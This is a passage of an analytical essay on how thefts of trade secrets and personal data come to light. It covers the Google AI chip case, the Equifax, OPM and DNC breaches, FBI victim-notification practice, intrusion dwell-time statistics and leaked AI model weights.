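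The strongest evidence of use before the pitch is a video Ding submitted with his application to MiraclePlus. Prosecutors said he presented it as a demonstration of his own product, although it showed him explaining technology built by Google. But he may have explained it from memory, without using the files he copied.

Google therefore heard about an attempt to profit from the knowledge in the stolen files, but may not have seen anyone use the files themselves. The connection is weaker than in the AMSC case, where the turbine was running the stolen code, but the practical effect was similar because the search for money brought the thief to other people's attention.

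Google might also have found the uploads without the tip. Ding had resigned two or three days before it arrived, three weeks after an investigator questioned him about taking files, and a check on a departing employee could have covered his earlier activity. But no such check had found anything when the tip arrived, and he was due to fly out nine days later.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of that intention, but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution,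 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. (Miller gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000.)

The American government nevertheless imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities on 19 October. It used a law against foreigners who take part in or benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was appealing his conviction that month.

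Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A better-organised thief would probably not have promised on stage in Beijing to replicate Google's platform while still employed by Google. The case is good evidence that a careless thief with a start-up to promote can give himself away, but little can be inferred from it about an intelligence service that had obtained the same files.

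### Uses that nobody would have recognised

Commercial use reveals a theft if the product reaches people who can recognise where it came from, and having many customers doesn't guarantee that. A wind farm's owner would probably have noticed nothing odd about Sinovel's software if it worked. AMSC's engineers could recognise the software, so a single turbine was enough to reveal the theft to them.

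If Zhisuan had succeeded, its product might have been less revealing than its pitch. Its software would have run inside data centres, where customers who rented computing power would have seen the speed and the price but not the code or the design of the machines. Google's engineers would have had no obvious way to examine it. (An AI model at least gives its users answers, from which its owner may be able to recognise a copy.)

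A thief can also remove the recognisable features. Sinovel's engineers could have studied AMSC's code to learn how it controlled the current, then written their own program to do the same thing. That would have taken longer and required people who understood the code, reducing what Sinovel gained from the theft. Running stolen software unchanged takes the least time and skill, but it also leaves the most for its developers to recognise. DeBlasio found a similar conflict between profit and concealment among password thieves.

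Stolen data is even harder to detect when it is used to guide research, because the thief need not copy anything into the product. *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears* (Miller, 2026) reports that Steve Novak, a defence expert at Ding's trial, testified that nobody could reproduce Google's system from the documents, but that some of their information would be valuable to competitors. A competitor could learn which designs Google had chosen, how well they performed and which problems to expect.

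Suppose a company is choosing between ten chip layouts, only one of which works well, and each trial costs $4 million. If it tries them in random order, it needs (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 trials on average to find the right one. If stolen test results rule out seven of the layouts, leaving three, the average falls to (3 + 1)/2 = 2 trials. The company saves $14 million on average and ends up with the same chip.

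Inspecting that chip could not reveal the theft, because an honest company would have built the same one. The only difference is that the thief finishes sooner, which is weak evidence because an honest company would have a one-in-five chance of finding the right layout within two trials. The failed experiments that the thief avoided provide even less evidence, because they never took place. If a laboratory used stolen model weights only to guide its own research, the theft would be similarly hard to detect from its products.

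The victim of such a theft may still see some sign of it, but the sign is likely to be ambiguous. If Sinovel had rewritten the software, AMSC would still have lost its largest customer, and the rejected shipment might have been the only clue. Sinovel said it ended the relationship because AMSC had not kept to its contract, and customers often leave suppliers for that reason.

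## Equifax, 2017: stolen records that were never seen in use

Equifax, an American company that compiles people's borrowing histories and sells them to lenders, had no hint of a theft like the one AMSC got when Sinovel stopped buying. In 2017 intruders copied the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of nearly half of all Americans from its databases. Banks, employers and tax authorities use the Social Security number to identify people, and it hardly ever changes. Equifax's staff found the intrusion during a routine check that had nothing to do with the theft. Two and a half years after the theft, the FBI still had no evidence that anyone had used the data.

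### An expired certificate

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal activities for Congress, reconstructed the intrusion in *Data Protection* (2018) from Equifax's documents and interviews with its staff. On 8 March 2017, a government centre publicised a flaw in Apache Struts, a common toolkit for building websites. Equifax forwarded the notice to its administrators, but its outdated mailing list left out the people who should have installed the fix. On 10 March, someone found the flaw on the Equifax website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They confirmed that they could run commands there but took nothing.

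On 13 May, in what GAO treats as a separate incident, attackers entered through the same website and began searching for personal data. They found usernames and passwords that Equifax had stored without encryption, which let them into 48 databases besides the three that served the website. They ran about 9,000 queries and sent the results out in small portions over encrypted connections, so the transfers looked like normal web traffic.

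Equifax had installed a device to inspect this traffic, but the device could read encrypted traffic only with a valid digital certificate, a small file that proves a computer's identity and has an expiry date. The certificate had expired, so the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected. GAO puts the expiry about ten months before the breach. A congressional staff report, summarised in the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), puts it 19 months before the breach was discovered, which would be around the start of 2016. Either way, the device inspected none of the encrypted traffic during the theft. The committee's staff also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring important parts of its network.

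On 29 July an administrator replaced the certificate during a routine check. The device began inspecting traffic again, and the administrator noticed commands that weren't part of normal operations. The attack had lasted about 76 days. Equifax took the website offline the next day and told the FBI on 2 August.

Equifax clearly detected the breach itself, but the timing was mostly luck. It might have caught the attackers within days if someone had renewed the certificate in April. If the certificate had stayed expired for another year, the device would still not have detected them, and no known use of the stolen data would have prompted anyone to look.

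Equifax could also work out much of what it had lost. The attackers deleted log files every day, according to the indictment that Krebs on Security (2020) describes, but they left enough other logs for Equifax to recover their queries. Staff reran the queries on a separate system to see what each had returned, then matched incomplete records to people. Their first estimate was 143 million Americans, which later rose to at least 145.5 million, plus nearly a million people in other countries. Yahoo's investigators couldn't do the same for the 2013 theft because they never found the intrusion and so had no queries to rerun.

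### What people looking for the data saw

In February 2019, about 18 months after the theft, the broadcaster CNBC published an investigation into where the data had gone. Gizmodo Australia reports that it drew on eight experts, including people who search criminal websites for stolen data. None of them knew where the data was. According to the extract in Slashdot's *The Stolen Equifax Data Has Never Been Found* (2019), the data had not appeared on any of the hundreds of underground sites that sell such data, and the experts had not seen anyone use it to impersonate victims or get into other websites.

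The first official answer came a year later, on 10 February 2020, when the Justice Department announced charges against four members of the 54th Research Institute, part of the Chinese military. At the news conference, a reporter asked whether there was evidence that anyone was already using the data. The FBI's deputy director, David Bowdich, replied, "There is not at this time," according to Rev's *Transcript* (2020). He added that, to its knowledge, the FBI had not seen the data used to target American officials, but that this might still happen.

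The table compares the case with Target's.

| | Target, 2013 | Equifax, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Main data taken | Payment card numbers | Names, birth dates and Social Security numbers |
| Number affected | About 40 million cards | At least 145.5 million Americans |
| Who took it | Criminals, whose haul soon went on sale | Four Chinese military officers, according to the indictment |
| Visible misuse | Fraudulent charges and card sales within weeks | None known to the FBI by February 2020 |
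| Who noticed | The US Justice Department | Equifax's own staff |
| Time from entry to discovery | 30 days | About 76 days |

Target's intruders revealed themselves in less than half the time Equifax's own staff took to discover their breach. If Equifax had relied on misuse of the stolen records to alert it, it would have waited at least 30 months, unless an outsider had noticed the intrusion for some other reason.

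### Three explanations of silence

The thieves may not have used the data at all. They may have used it where nobody else could see. Or they may have used it in ordinary fraud, which victims and banks noticed but could not trace to Equifax. These are failures of use (*u*), visibility (*v*) and attribution (*a*) in the chain that leads from misuse to a warning.

Copying a whole database can be easier than picking out the useful records, so an intelligence service interested in a few thousand people may take records on 145 million and never look at most of them. Bowdich called the theft "very broad collection". A state can also set the data aside. According to GAO's *Data Breaches* (2019), one company that sells identity protection said state-backed thieves can wait much longer than criminals before using personal data, if they use it at all.

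If the stolen records were used without outsiders noticing, the work would probably be done in an office. In *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, Barr said that such thefts can help China develop AI tools and create "intelligence targeting packages", meaning files on people whom spies might want to approach. A Social Security number is useful for this because it appears in many databases, so an analyst can use it to match one person's records from several thefts. The analyst can do this on a computer that no bank or security firm will see.

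Even if such work led to something visible, it would be hard to trace to a particular breach. An official who receives a suspicious offer from a stranger may report it, but is unlikely to know where the stranger got the official's name. It could have come from a breach other than Equifax, since Barr also blamed China for thefts from the US Office of Personnel Management, the health insurer Anthem and the hotel chain Marriott.

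The third explanation is that ordinary criminals may have used the records without anyone tracing the fraud to Equifax. If a criminal takes out a loan in someone else's name, the lender and the victim will eventually notice. A bank can use a stolen card's purchase history to find the shop that leaked the number, but a name, a birth date and a Social Security number have no such history. The victim has given the same details to employers, doctors, landlords and banks, any of which may have lost them.

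Ordinary identity fraud is common enough that it could hide many cases caused by the Equifax breach. According to Bureau of Justice Statistics figures that GAO quotes, about 1% of people aged 16 or over in the United States reported in 2016 that someone had opened a new account in their name or otherwise misused their personal information, not counting misuse of their existing accounts. At that rate, about 1.5 million of the people in the Equifax data would suffer such fraud in a year even without the breach. If the thieves had also used one stolen identity in a thousand within a year, there would have been about 145,000 more victims. That would have raised the number of cases in this group by only a tenth, and the additional victims would have looked much like the others.

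The stolen card numbers were easier to trace than the rest of the data. The indictment mentions about 200,000 of them, according to Winston & Strawn's *DOJ Charges Four Chinese Nationals in Equifax Data Breach* (2020). At the 2% to 5% fraud rate that Visa usually sees after a major breach, thieves would have misused 4,000 to 10,000 of them. If cardholders had used those cards to pay Equifax, banks could have traced the fraud to the company, since MasterCard needed only 122 cards to identify Neiman Marcus. Neither CNBC's experts nor Bowdich mentioned any such fraud. This is some evidence that the thieves were not ordinary criminals, though banks may have cancelled many of the cards once Equifax announced the breach.

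### Attempts to measure misuse

If researchers knew how often thieves misuse stolen identities, they could judge whether it was unusual that the stolen Equifax records were never seen in use. But the available figures mostly measure how often someone managed to trace a fraud to a breach.

In June 2007 GAO examined the 24 largest breaches that the news media had reported between January 2000 and June 2005. Its staff interviewed or wrote to the organisations, read testimony and court documents, and spoke to investigators where they could.

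| Evidence of identity theft | Breaches |
|---|---|
| Fraud on existing accounts | 3 |
| New accounts opened in victims' names | 1 |
| None known | 18 |
| Not enough information | 2 |

In all three cases of fraud on existing accounts, hackers had taken payment card numbers. Hackers had also broken into four universities, which often used Social Security numbers to identify students, but GAO found no identity theft linked to those breaches. The reason may be that banks can trace card fraud while nobody can trace other fraud. Or thieves may prefer cards. The Secret Service told GAO that using stolen card numbers is much less work than opening accounts in other people's names. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

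GAO acknowledged that victims in about 65% of the identity theft complaints the Federal Trade Commission received between October 2005 and August 2006 did not know or did not report how the thief had got their information. Police said some thieves wait a year or more before using data. Some organisations that reported no fraud also admitted they had no way to be sure there had been none.

GAO also describes a study in which a research firm looked for fraud directly, by searching credit applications for suspicious connections between people whose data had leaked in four breaches. The firm estimated that at most 0.10% of these people had become victims of new-account fraud as a result. At that rate, the Equifax breach would have led to at most about 145,000 victims, the same number as in the example above. But four breaches are a very small sample, and two of them had not exposed the kind of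 information needed to open an account, which would lower the estimate.

A better study would compare people whose data was stolen with similar people whose data was not. It would not need to trace any individual fraud to its source. If new-account fraud normally affects 1% of people a year and the theft raised this to 1.1%, there would be about 11,000 cases among a million affected people and 10,000 among a million others. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 145, so a gap of 1,000 would stand out.

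Such a study needs the list of victims, however, and GAO noted in 2007 that breached companies may be unable or unwilling to share one. For Equifax, it would also need a suitable comparison group, which is hard to find because more than half of the country's adults are on the list and the rest may have fewer loans and bank accounts. GAO's 2019 report describes a similar but smaller study, in which Vyacheslav Mikhed and Michael Vogan treated a 2012 breach at South Carolina's tax department as a natural experiment. The results GAO gives cover how people protected themselves, for example by freezing their credit reports, but not how often thieves used their data. This kind of comparison also wouldn't reveal whether an intelligence service had read the records in private.

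### The Office of Personnel Management

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal government's workforce, disclosed breaches that affected about 22 million people. The stolen records included background investigations, which can cover a person's mental health, drinking and gambling, as GAO's 2019 report notes. The United States attributed the theft to a Chinese intelligence operation, according to Axios' *How a loan scammer clouded the OPM breach's China link* (2018).

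Barrett and Zapotosky wrote in The Washington Post that the records also listed where people had lived and all their foreign contacts. The Post had reported in 2015 that China was building huge databases from hacked personal data and searching them for compromising details that could help it blackmail or recruit officials. American officials told the two reporters that Chinese intelligence could use the OPM records this way, but said they had seen no evidence of it yet.

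Some of the data then seemed to turn up in a fraud case. On 18 June 2018 federal prosecutors in Virginia announced that Kariva Cross, a Maryland woman, had pleaded guilty to taking part in a loan fraud. In 2015 and 2016, people using stolen identities had applied online for membership and loans at Langley Federal Credit Union, a cooperative bank. The credit union approved the loans before discovering the applicants were impostors. The original announcement, which survives in the Justice Department's *Woman Pleads Guilty to Bank Fraud Conspiracy and ID Theft* (2018), described a scheme to use the stolen information of OPM victims.

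The journalist who writes as Dissent looked for the evidence in the court filings. The closest thing there was a sentence in the statement of facts saying that many of the fraud victims had also been victims of the OPM breach and lived in Colorado, which Dissent did not find compelling (*Hackers stole feds’ information four years ago*, 2018). On 21 June the prosecutors added a note to their announcement, saying that numerous victims had identified themselves as victims of the OPM breach but that the government was still investigating where the defendants had got the data.

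The Justice Department went further in a letter to Senator Mark Warner, which CU Times (2018) reported on 11 July. FEDagent's *DOJ Admits Error in Claiming Link Between Identity Theft and OPM Data* reports that the announcement had implied a "premature conclusion" that the OPM breach was the exclusive and known source of the victims' data. In the letter, which Federal News Network also quotes, the department said the victims had other things in common "in terms of employment and location", so their data might have come from somewhere else.

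The victims' shared employment makes their presence in the OPM records much weaker evidence that the stolen data came from OPM. The OPM breach affected roughly one American adult in twelve. If a fraudster had picked ten people at random from the whole country, the chance that all ten would be OPM victims is about one in 50 billion, so ten out of ten would be overwhelming evidence. But suppose the fraudster had stolen the staff list of an employer where 90% of people were in the OPM records. The chance of ten out of ten is then 0.9^10, or about 35%, and the result would be only about three times as likely if the data had come from OPM. The small bank that bought back its Target cards had much stronger evidence, because its customers had little in common apart from their bank and where they shopped.

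The department has not given the public another source either. Representative Gerry Connolly later complained that it had declined to disclose how the defendants obtained the information, according to Augusta Free Press' *Connolly requests OPM update on 2015 data breach*. The case therefore remains a possible misuse of OPM data with no identified source, as one would expect under the third explanation of silence. It came to light because a lender lost money, and even with two guilty pleas the prosecutors could not publicly connect it to a particular theft.

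People can also blame a famous breach for things it did not cause. In August 2019 a former employee of the border agency admitted running up about $34,664 in debt on travel, furniture and other things, then telling her lenders that someone had stolen her identity in the OPM breach. The lenders believed her and wrote off the debts, according to the Justice Department's *Former CBP Employee Pleads Guilty to Using OPM Data Breach* (2019). A count of the frauds that victims attribute to a breach can therefore be too high as well as too low.

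OPM's insurance records are a poor measure of how much the stolen data was misused. By November 2018 the agency had committed about $421 million to credit monitoring, insurance and similar services for the victims. About 3 million people had used these services by the end of that September, and about 61 had received insurance payments averaging $1,800 each, or roughly $110,000 in total. But the insurance covers certain costs of restoring an identity, and most victims may have had no such costs to claim. At the national rate of 1% for new-account fraud and similar misuse, about 30,000 of those 3 million people would have been victims in a single year even if nobody had misused the OPM data. Sixty-one claims cannot show whether the true number was higher or lower. Senator Warner was still urging the agency to keep the protection in 2025, as reported in The Record's *OPM urged to continue identity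 protection contracts*.

### Whether silence points to a spy

Because the stolen data had not turned up, most of the experts CNBC consulted in 2019 concluded that the Equifax thieves worked for a foreign government. Terry Ray of the security company Imperva called the data's absence "a likely confirmation that the attacker was a nation-state", according to OODA Loop. The indictment a year later supported their conclusion, but one correct guess does not show that the reasoning is reliable.

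The absence of the stolen data is stronger evidence of a state thief if data stolen by criminals rarely stays out of sight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large stolen database has a 95% chance of staying out of sight for 18 months if a state took it, and a 30% chance if criminals did. That outcome is then about three times as likely with a state. Someone who initially thought a state was 20% likely to be responsible should now think it about 44% likely, a substantial change but far from confirmation. If databases stolen by criminals stay out of sight 70% of the time, the figure rises only to about 25%.

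The earlier cases suggest that criminals can be quiet for a long time. As far as is known, nobody noticed for three years that Yahoo's database was on sale, and most of the breaches that Tripwire found had left no public sign. The sites in Tripwire's sample were mostly obscure and nobody was watching them, whereas professionals were searching specifically for the Equifax data. Their failure to find it is good evidence that nobody was selling it widely, because a seller would have wanted to mention Equifax's name. It is much weaker evidence that nobody had used the data for fraud. It also cannot distinguish theft by a state from a quiet sale by hackers to an intelligence agency, a possibility that Gizmodo Australia's article mentions.

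Bowdich said the FBI's investigation began with at most 40 internet addresses of servers around the world and a handful of malicious programs. The attackers had routed their traffic through 34 servers in nearly 20 countries, and agents followed it using logs, copies of computers and legal orders until they could name four suspects. No court has tested the accusation because the suspects are out of American reach. Equifax had found the intruders and reported them within days, while many of those traces still existed. Without that report, no fraud or sale would have alerted the FBI to the breach.

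## The Democratic National Committee, 2015–2016: a warning from intelligence

In September 2015, an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the central organisation of the American Democratic Party, to say that hackers were in its network. No stolen DNC document appeared in public until June 2016, and there is no public sign that anyone had misused the committee's data before the call. The case therefore shows that outsiders can notice a breach before anyone misuses the data. But the DNC then searched for seven months without finding the hackers the agent had described.

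### A call to the help desk

FBI Special Agent Adrian Hawkins phoned the DNC to say that hackers the bureau called "the Dukes" had broken into at least one of its computers, according to The New York Times' *The Perfect Weapon*. The FBI had spent years trying to get the same group out of unclassified email systems at the White House, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The DNC's switchboard transferred Hawkins to the help desk, which passed him to Yared Tamene, the contractor who ran the committee's IT.

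Tamene described the call under oath in the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes* (2017). The agent asked him to look for web traffic to an address with a particular ending, but gave him no dates or times, and no internet address for either end of the connection. The agent also asked him to search as quietly as possible, to avoid alerting anyone who might be in the network. Tamene's team read about the Dukes on computers outside the DNC, found one useful article and checked the logs for the signs it described, but found none.

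Tamene rated his concern at four or five out of ten. Security firms each invent their own names for hackers, and he did not realise at the time that the Dukes were also called APT29 and Cozy Bear. This may have kept him from finding better descriptions of their methods. He recalled that the agent first mentioned Russia in November, without saying that the hackers worked for its government. According to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *US officially accuses Russia of leaking DNC emails* (2016), the FBI had suspected a group backed by the Russian government from its first contact, but took months to tell the DNC.

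The two men spoke at least once a month. Tamene understood that the agent's information came from other intelligence agencies and was already three weeks to a month old. When they met early in 2016, the agent gave him four or five strips of paper stapled together. Each showed the time of some suspicious traffic, but the FBI had blacked out the addresses. The times were from December, so Tamene's team searched the logs from November to January and again found nothing. He had begun to wonder whether the DNC's firewall, which filters and records traffic, was keeping the right logs. The DNC began using a new firewall in March, but it could not show what had happened before then.

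Next, the agent sent a list of DNC email addresses that the same hackers had targeted with phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords. This was the first part of the FBI's warning that Tamene could confirm, because the subject lines and times matched the DNC's records. But the attack had apparently failed, since the spam filter had stopped all but one of the messages and the recipient had deleted that one unopened.

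In early April the FBI asked for records of the DNC's email traffic. These came to about 15 gigabytes, and Tamene needed permission from the committee's lawyers and managers to release them. He sent them on 29 April.

### Two groups in one network

The day before, an alarm had gone off because someone on one of the DNC's servers was opening several users' password stores, which no legitimate user would do. Tamene's concern rose to its highest level. He testified that the alarm had "nothing to do with anything that the FBI had said".

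These intruders belonged to a different Russian group, Fancy Bear. On 1 May the DNC brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, whose tools found both groups within about 15 days. Together, the groups had broken into about 38 computers. The DNC and CrowdStrike removed both groups between 10 and 13 June.

| | Cozy Bear | Fancy Bear |
|---|---|---|
| Other names | APT29, the Dukes | APT28 |
| First evidence | The FBI's call, September 2015 | The DNC's own alarm, 28 April 2016 |
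| Category | External notification | Self-detection |
| Confirmation | CrowdStrike, May 2016 | CrowdStrike, May 2016 |
| Known use of what it took | None in public | Publication from June 2016 |

The publication began almost at once. The DNC gave its story to The Washington Post, which ran it on 14 June, and the next day someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 began posting DNC documents. WikiLeaks published about 20,000 of the committee's emails on 22 July. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* identifies Guccifer 2.0 as an invention of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, to which Fancy Bear belongs. In July 2018 the Justice Department indicted twelve GRU officers, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of the Democratic National Committee* records. (Six months before that, The Moscow Times' *Dutch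 Spies Exposed Russian Hackers in U.S. Election Meddling* had named Cozy Bear as the suspected source of the leak.)

If the DNC's alarm had failed on 28 April, Guccifer 2.0 would presumably still have revealed the theft, perhaps seven weeks later. Cozy Bear would not have exposed itself this way, because it did not publish whatever it took. The DNC confirmed Cozy Bear's presence only because a noisier group had given it a reason to hire specialists. Tamene did not know whether his own tools would ever have found Cozy Bear.

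The case also shows how much dwell time depends on what counts as discovery. The activity that prompted the first call dated from July or August 2015. Cozy Bear's known dwell time was therefore a month or two if measured to that call, but at least eight months if measured to CrowdStrike's confirmation.

### What the FBI's information rested on

It is still not publicly clear what prompted the first call. Much of the Senate report's section on what the intelligence agencies knew is redacted. Tamene's testimony that the FBI was passing on other agencies' information is second-hand, but it fits what journalists and one retired official have since described.

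The best-known account comes from the newspaper de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur, which reported in January 2018 that the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, had broken into Cozy Bear's computers in mid-2014. According to Satter and Corder of the Associated Press, the AIVD watched the group for at least a year and caught the hackers on camera. The Moscow Times reports that about ten of them worked in a university building near Red Square, where the AIVD had taken over a security camera. The Irish Times' *The spies who beat Russian hackers at their own game* states that the Dutch first alerted the United States to the hacking of the DNC in the summer of 2015, which would be shortly before the FBI's call.

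The timing is suggestive, but the Dutch report relies on six unnamed American and Dutch sources. Dark Reading's *Dutch Intel Agency Reportedly Helped US Attribute DNC Hack to Russia* (2018) reports that the AIVD helped American officials establish who was responsible, but those officials could have known of the break-in before they received that help.

The account of Britain's role comes from Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. In The Daily Beast's *The Brits Told Us the Russians Were Hacking Our Election*, he described intercepted Russian messages that contained DNC data. He said the messages showed that there had been an intrusion and that something had been taken, but that he "had no way of knowing what". His account is compatible with the Dutch one, since two agencies could easily have noticed the same hackers.

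An agency with this kind of access can identify a victim without seeing any misuse. A hidden program on the victim's computer usually gets its instructions from a server that the hackers control. Anyone watching that server sees the internet address of every computer that connects to it, and public registers show which organisation or internet provider holds the address. This would explain why the FBI asked Tamene about web traffic. One connection to the server may be enough to identify the victim, whereas a bank has to compare many cards to work out where thieves stole them. Intercepted messages can also reveal the victim if they carry its files, while a camera mainly shows who the hackers are.

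GCHQ saw misuse only if sending a stolen file to a colleague counts as using it. Someone could defend the strong claim with that definition, but then nearly every thief uses the data, because copying it out of a network means sending it somewhere. The claim would be true but would no longer distinguish a thief who sells a database from one who only stores it.

The chance of a warning without misuse, called *r* in the first section, can be broken down in much the same way as the chance of a warning from misuse:

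r = w × i × n

Here *w* is the chance that an agency is watching these hackers while they steal from this victim, *i* the chance that it recognises the victim, and *n* the chance that it tells the victim. With invented values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, *r* is 0.06. Because *r* does not depend on what the thief later does with the files, keeping stolen emails or model weights private does not protect the thief from an agency that is already watching.

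These warnings also tend to come in groups. If a group of hackers breaks into 50 organisations, the values above imply that three would receive a warning on average. But the expected number is 15 if an agency is watching the hackers (a 20% chance) and zero if none is. The DNC benefited from the FBI having followed the Dukes for years because they kept attacking the government.

### Why the warning was late and vague

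Every warning puts the agency's access at risk. If the FBI had named the hackers' server, the DNC might have blocked it, or mentioned it in an email that the hackers could read. The hackers would then have known that someone was watching and could have moved to a new server, and the agency might have lost track of all their other victims. Because of this danger, Tamene reported the agent's calls to his supervisor only in person or by phone. An agency that got its information from an ally usually needs the ally's permission to pass it on, which can add to the delay.

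Fortune (2016) reported that in the summer of 2015, officials told congressional leaders in a secret briefing that two Russian intelligence agencies or their proxies were targeting the DNC. A special codeword restricted the material to a small number of people. Officials also said that the National Security Agency and other agencies sometimes delay telling the targets of foreign spying. Some politicians therefore probably knew about the threat before the DNC's IT director.

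Removing details from a warning makes it much harder to check. Suppose people at the DNC opened a million web connections a day. The first call concerned traffic in July or August, which would have been about 62 million connections. If the FBI had given a time accurate to the second, Tamene's team would have had about 12 to examine. Even without a time, the server's address might have left only a handful. With only the ending of a web address, the team had to search all the traffic from both months, and the search could succeed only if the firewall had recorded that part of the address.

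Congressional investigators blamed both the DNC and the FBI. A committee report filed with a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) found that the DNC had not taken the intrusion seriously enough, and that the FBI should have pressed the DNC's senior managers harder. According to CyberScoop, a later Senate report criticised the FBI for a "victim-driven" approach, in which it relied on the DNC for access to the computers instead of treating them as a crime scene, and so investigated without the necessary urgency.

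Tamene had an interest in showing that he had done his best, but the blacked-out strips of paper support his complaint that the FBI gave him too little. But the FBI's vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, because CrowdStrike found Cozy Bear in about two weeks once it had put its own tools on the DNC's computers. If Hawkins had reached an executive in September who was willing to pay for specialists, the specialists would quite possibly have found the group that autumn without more detail from the FBI.

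The government also had trouble passing the warning on internally. Susan Rice, the president's national security adviser, and Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, learned of the intrusion from the newspapers in June 2016. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, officials at first saw it as ordinary espionage. Daniel was not surprised, because spies had targeted earlier presidential campaigns. Hardly anyone had considered that Russia might publish what it took.

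### An audit of the FBI's warnings

The DNC was one of thousands of organisations that the FBI warned in those years. In 2019 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*, which covers November 2014 to December 2017. The auditors interviewed staff at FBI headquarters and six field offices, met officials from two other agencies, and heard from 14 organisations that had received warnings. They also examined Cyber Guardian, the FBI's database for tracking its warnings, which listed 20,803 warnings by the end of 2017.

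Agents told the auditors what a victim needs in order to act on a warning. The table compares their list with what Tamene remembered receiving.

| What a victim needs | First call, September 2015 | Meeting, early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| The internet addresses affected | Not given | Blacked out |
| The date or dates of the activity | Not given | Given |
| Something to look for in the logs | The ending of a web address | Apparently the same ending |

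Most of the 14 organisations thought highly of the FBI, but seven said that at least one warning had come too late, or with too little detail, for them to do anything meaningful about it. With so few organisations, the true share with such a complaint could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 77%, even if the auditors had chosen them at random. Comments from FBI staff are perhaps better evidence of a general problem. Staff at headquarters and in the field acknowledged that timeliness was a problem, and some agents had needed to get information declassified before they could share it.

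The FBI could not tell whether it had warned everyone it should have, because the database was unreliable. At least 61 warnings had dates earlier than the incidents they concerned. Agents were supposed to request warnings on a special form that would flag them for the database, but 29 of the 31 field agents interviewed did not use the form, and five had never heard of it. Six contractors searched the FBI's case files by hand every day for warnings that had not been flagged, but they could not read the details of the most sensitive cases, which only the agents working on them and a few others can open.

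In one national security case, the auditors looked for warnings to victims whom agents had filed under the wrong label, and found only 34% of those warnings in the database. FBI staff explained that they had concentrated on criminal cases at first and did not fully enter national security cases until the end of 2015. The first calls to the DNC date from that period.

The rules leave room for delay. Attorney General guidelines require investigators to notify victims unless this would interfere with an investigation. The FBI's cyber policy goes further, but when a warning might interfere, it tells agents only to *consider* giving one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which obtained the FBI's procedures through a lawsuit, describes a stronger duty. According to its *FBI Victim Notification Procedures ‘Unreliable’ and ‘Incomplete’* (2019), the procedures called for notification even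 when it might disrupt another investigation or an intelligence operation. The auditors also quote a policy of warning victims to the extent that it does not interfere with intelligence sources and methods, which an agent who wanted to protect a source could have cited.

The audit made 13 recommendations. The FBI was already planning to replace Cyber Guardian in fiscal year 2019 with a new system called CyNERGY. The auditors expected CyNERGY to prevent some typing errors, but staff would still have to enter some data by hand, and agents would still have to use the right form.

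### Spies who stay for months

Victims of espionage who receive no warning have to find the intruder themselves, often long after the break-in. According to Mandiant, intrusions that use the BRICKSTORM backdoor last 393 days on average. A victim that keeps logs for the usual 90 days and finds such an intruder on day 393 has lost the record of the first 303 days, including the break-in. In an espionage case of median length, 122 days, it would have lost the first 32 days.

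Ordinary security software may not help. *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (ilantz, 2026) explains that intruders often put BRICKSTORM on network-edge devices that cannot run such software, and that the program can stay in a device's working memory. Some intruders also delete logs or disguise their changes to files. A victim that can't establish what the intruders took may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so.

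Mandiant can calculate a dwell time only for an intrusion that somebody has found. Suppose spies break into 100 organisations, and 60 eventually find out, with a published median of 122 days. The median for all 100 would be the time to around the fiftieth discovery, which is longer than about five-sixths of the times in the published data. If only 40 ever found out, the published figure could still be 122 days, but the median for all 100 would have no finite value because most of the intrusions would never be discovered.

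For the same reason, better detection can make dwell times look worse. If investigators learn to recognise BRICKSTORM and find ten intrusions that are more than a year old, the median will probably rise. Mandiant attributes the 2025 increase in its overall median largely to espionage and to North Koreans in IT jobs, whose cases also had a median of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed in 2025, up from 8%. Spies may have become more active or better at hiding, but investigators may also have found more of them.

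An intelligence agency that can watch the hackers' server could estimate what is missing from these statistics. If it saw connections from 50 victims and learned that only ten had already noticed the intruders, it could conclude that victims had so far missed about 80% of that group's intrusions. To do this across its cases, the FBI would need much better records than Cyber Guardian held. The result would still cover only hackers whom some agency was watching, who are probably not the ones who hide best.

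## AI model weights that leaked in public

None of the thieves in the earlier cases is known to have taken a trained AI model, but model weights have leaked from the image generator NovelAI in 2022, from Meta in 2023 and from the French developer Mistral in 2024. In all three cases the files ended up where anyone could download them, so people noticed quickly. A copy is harder to recognise when someone runs it behind a website and shows only its answers. Researchers have developed tests to identify such copies, but the owner first has to suspect a particular service.

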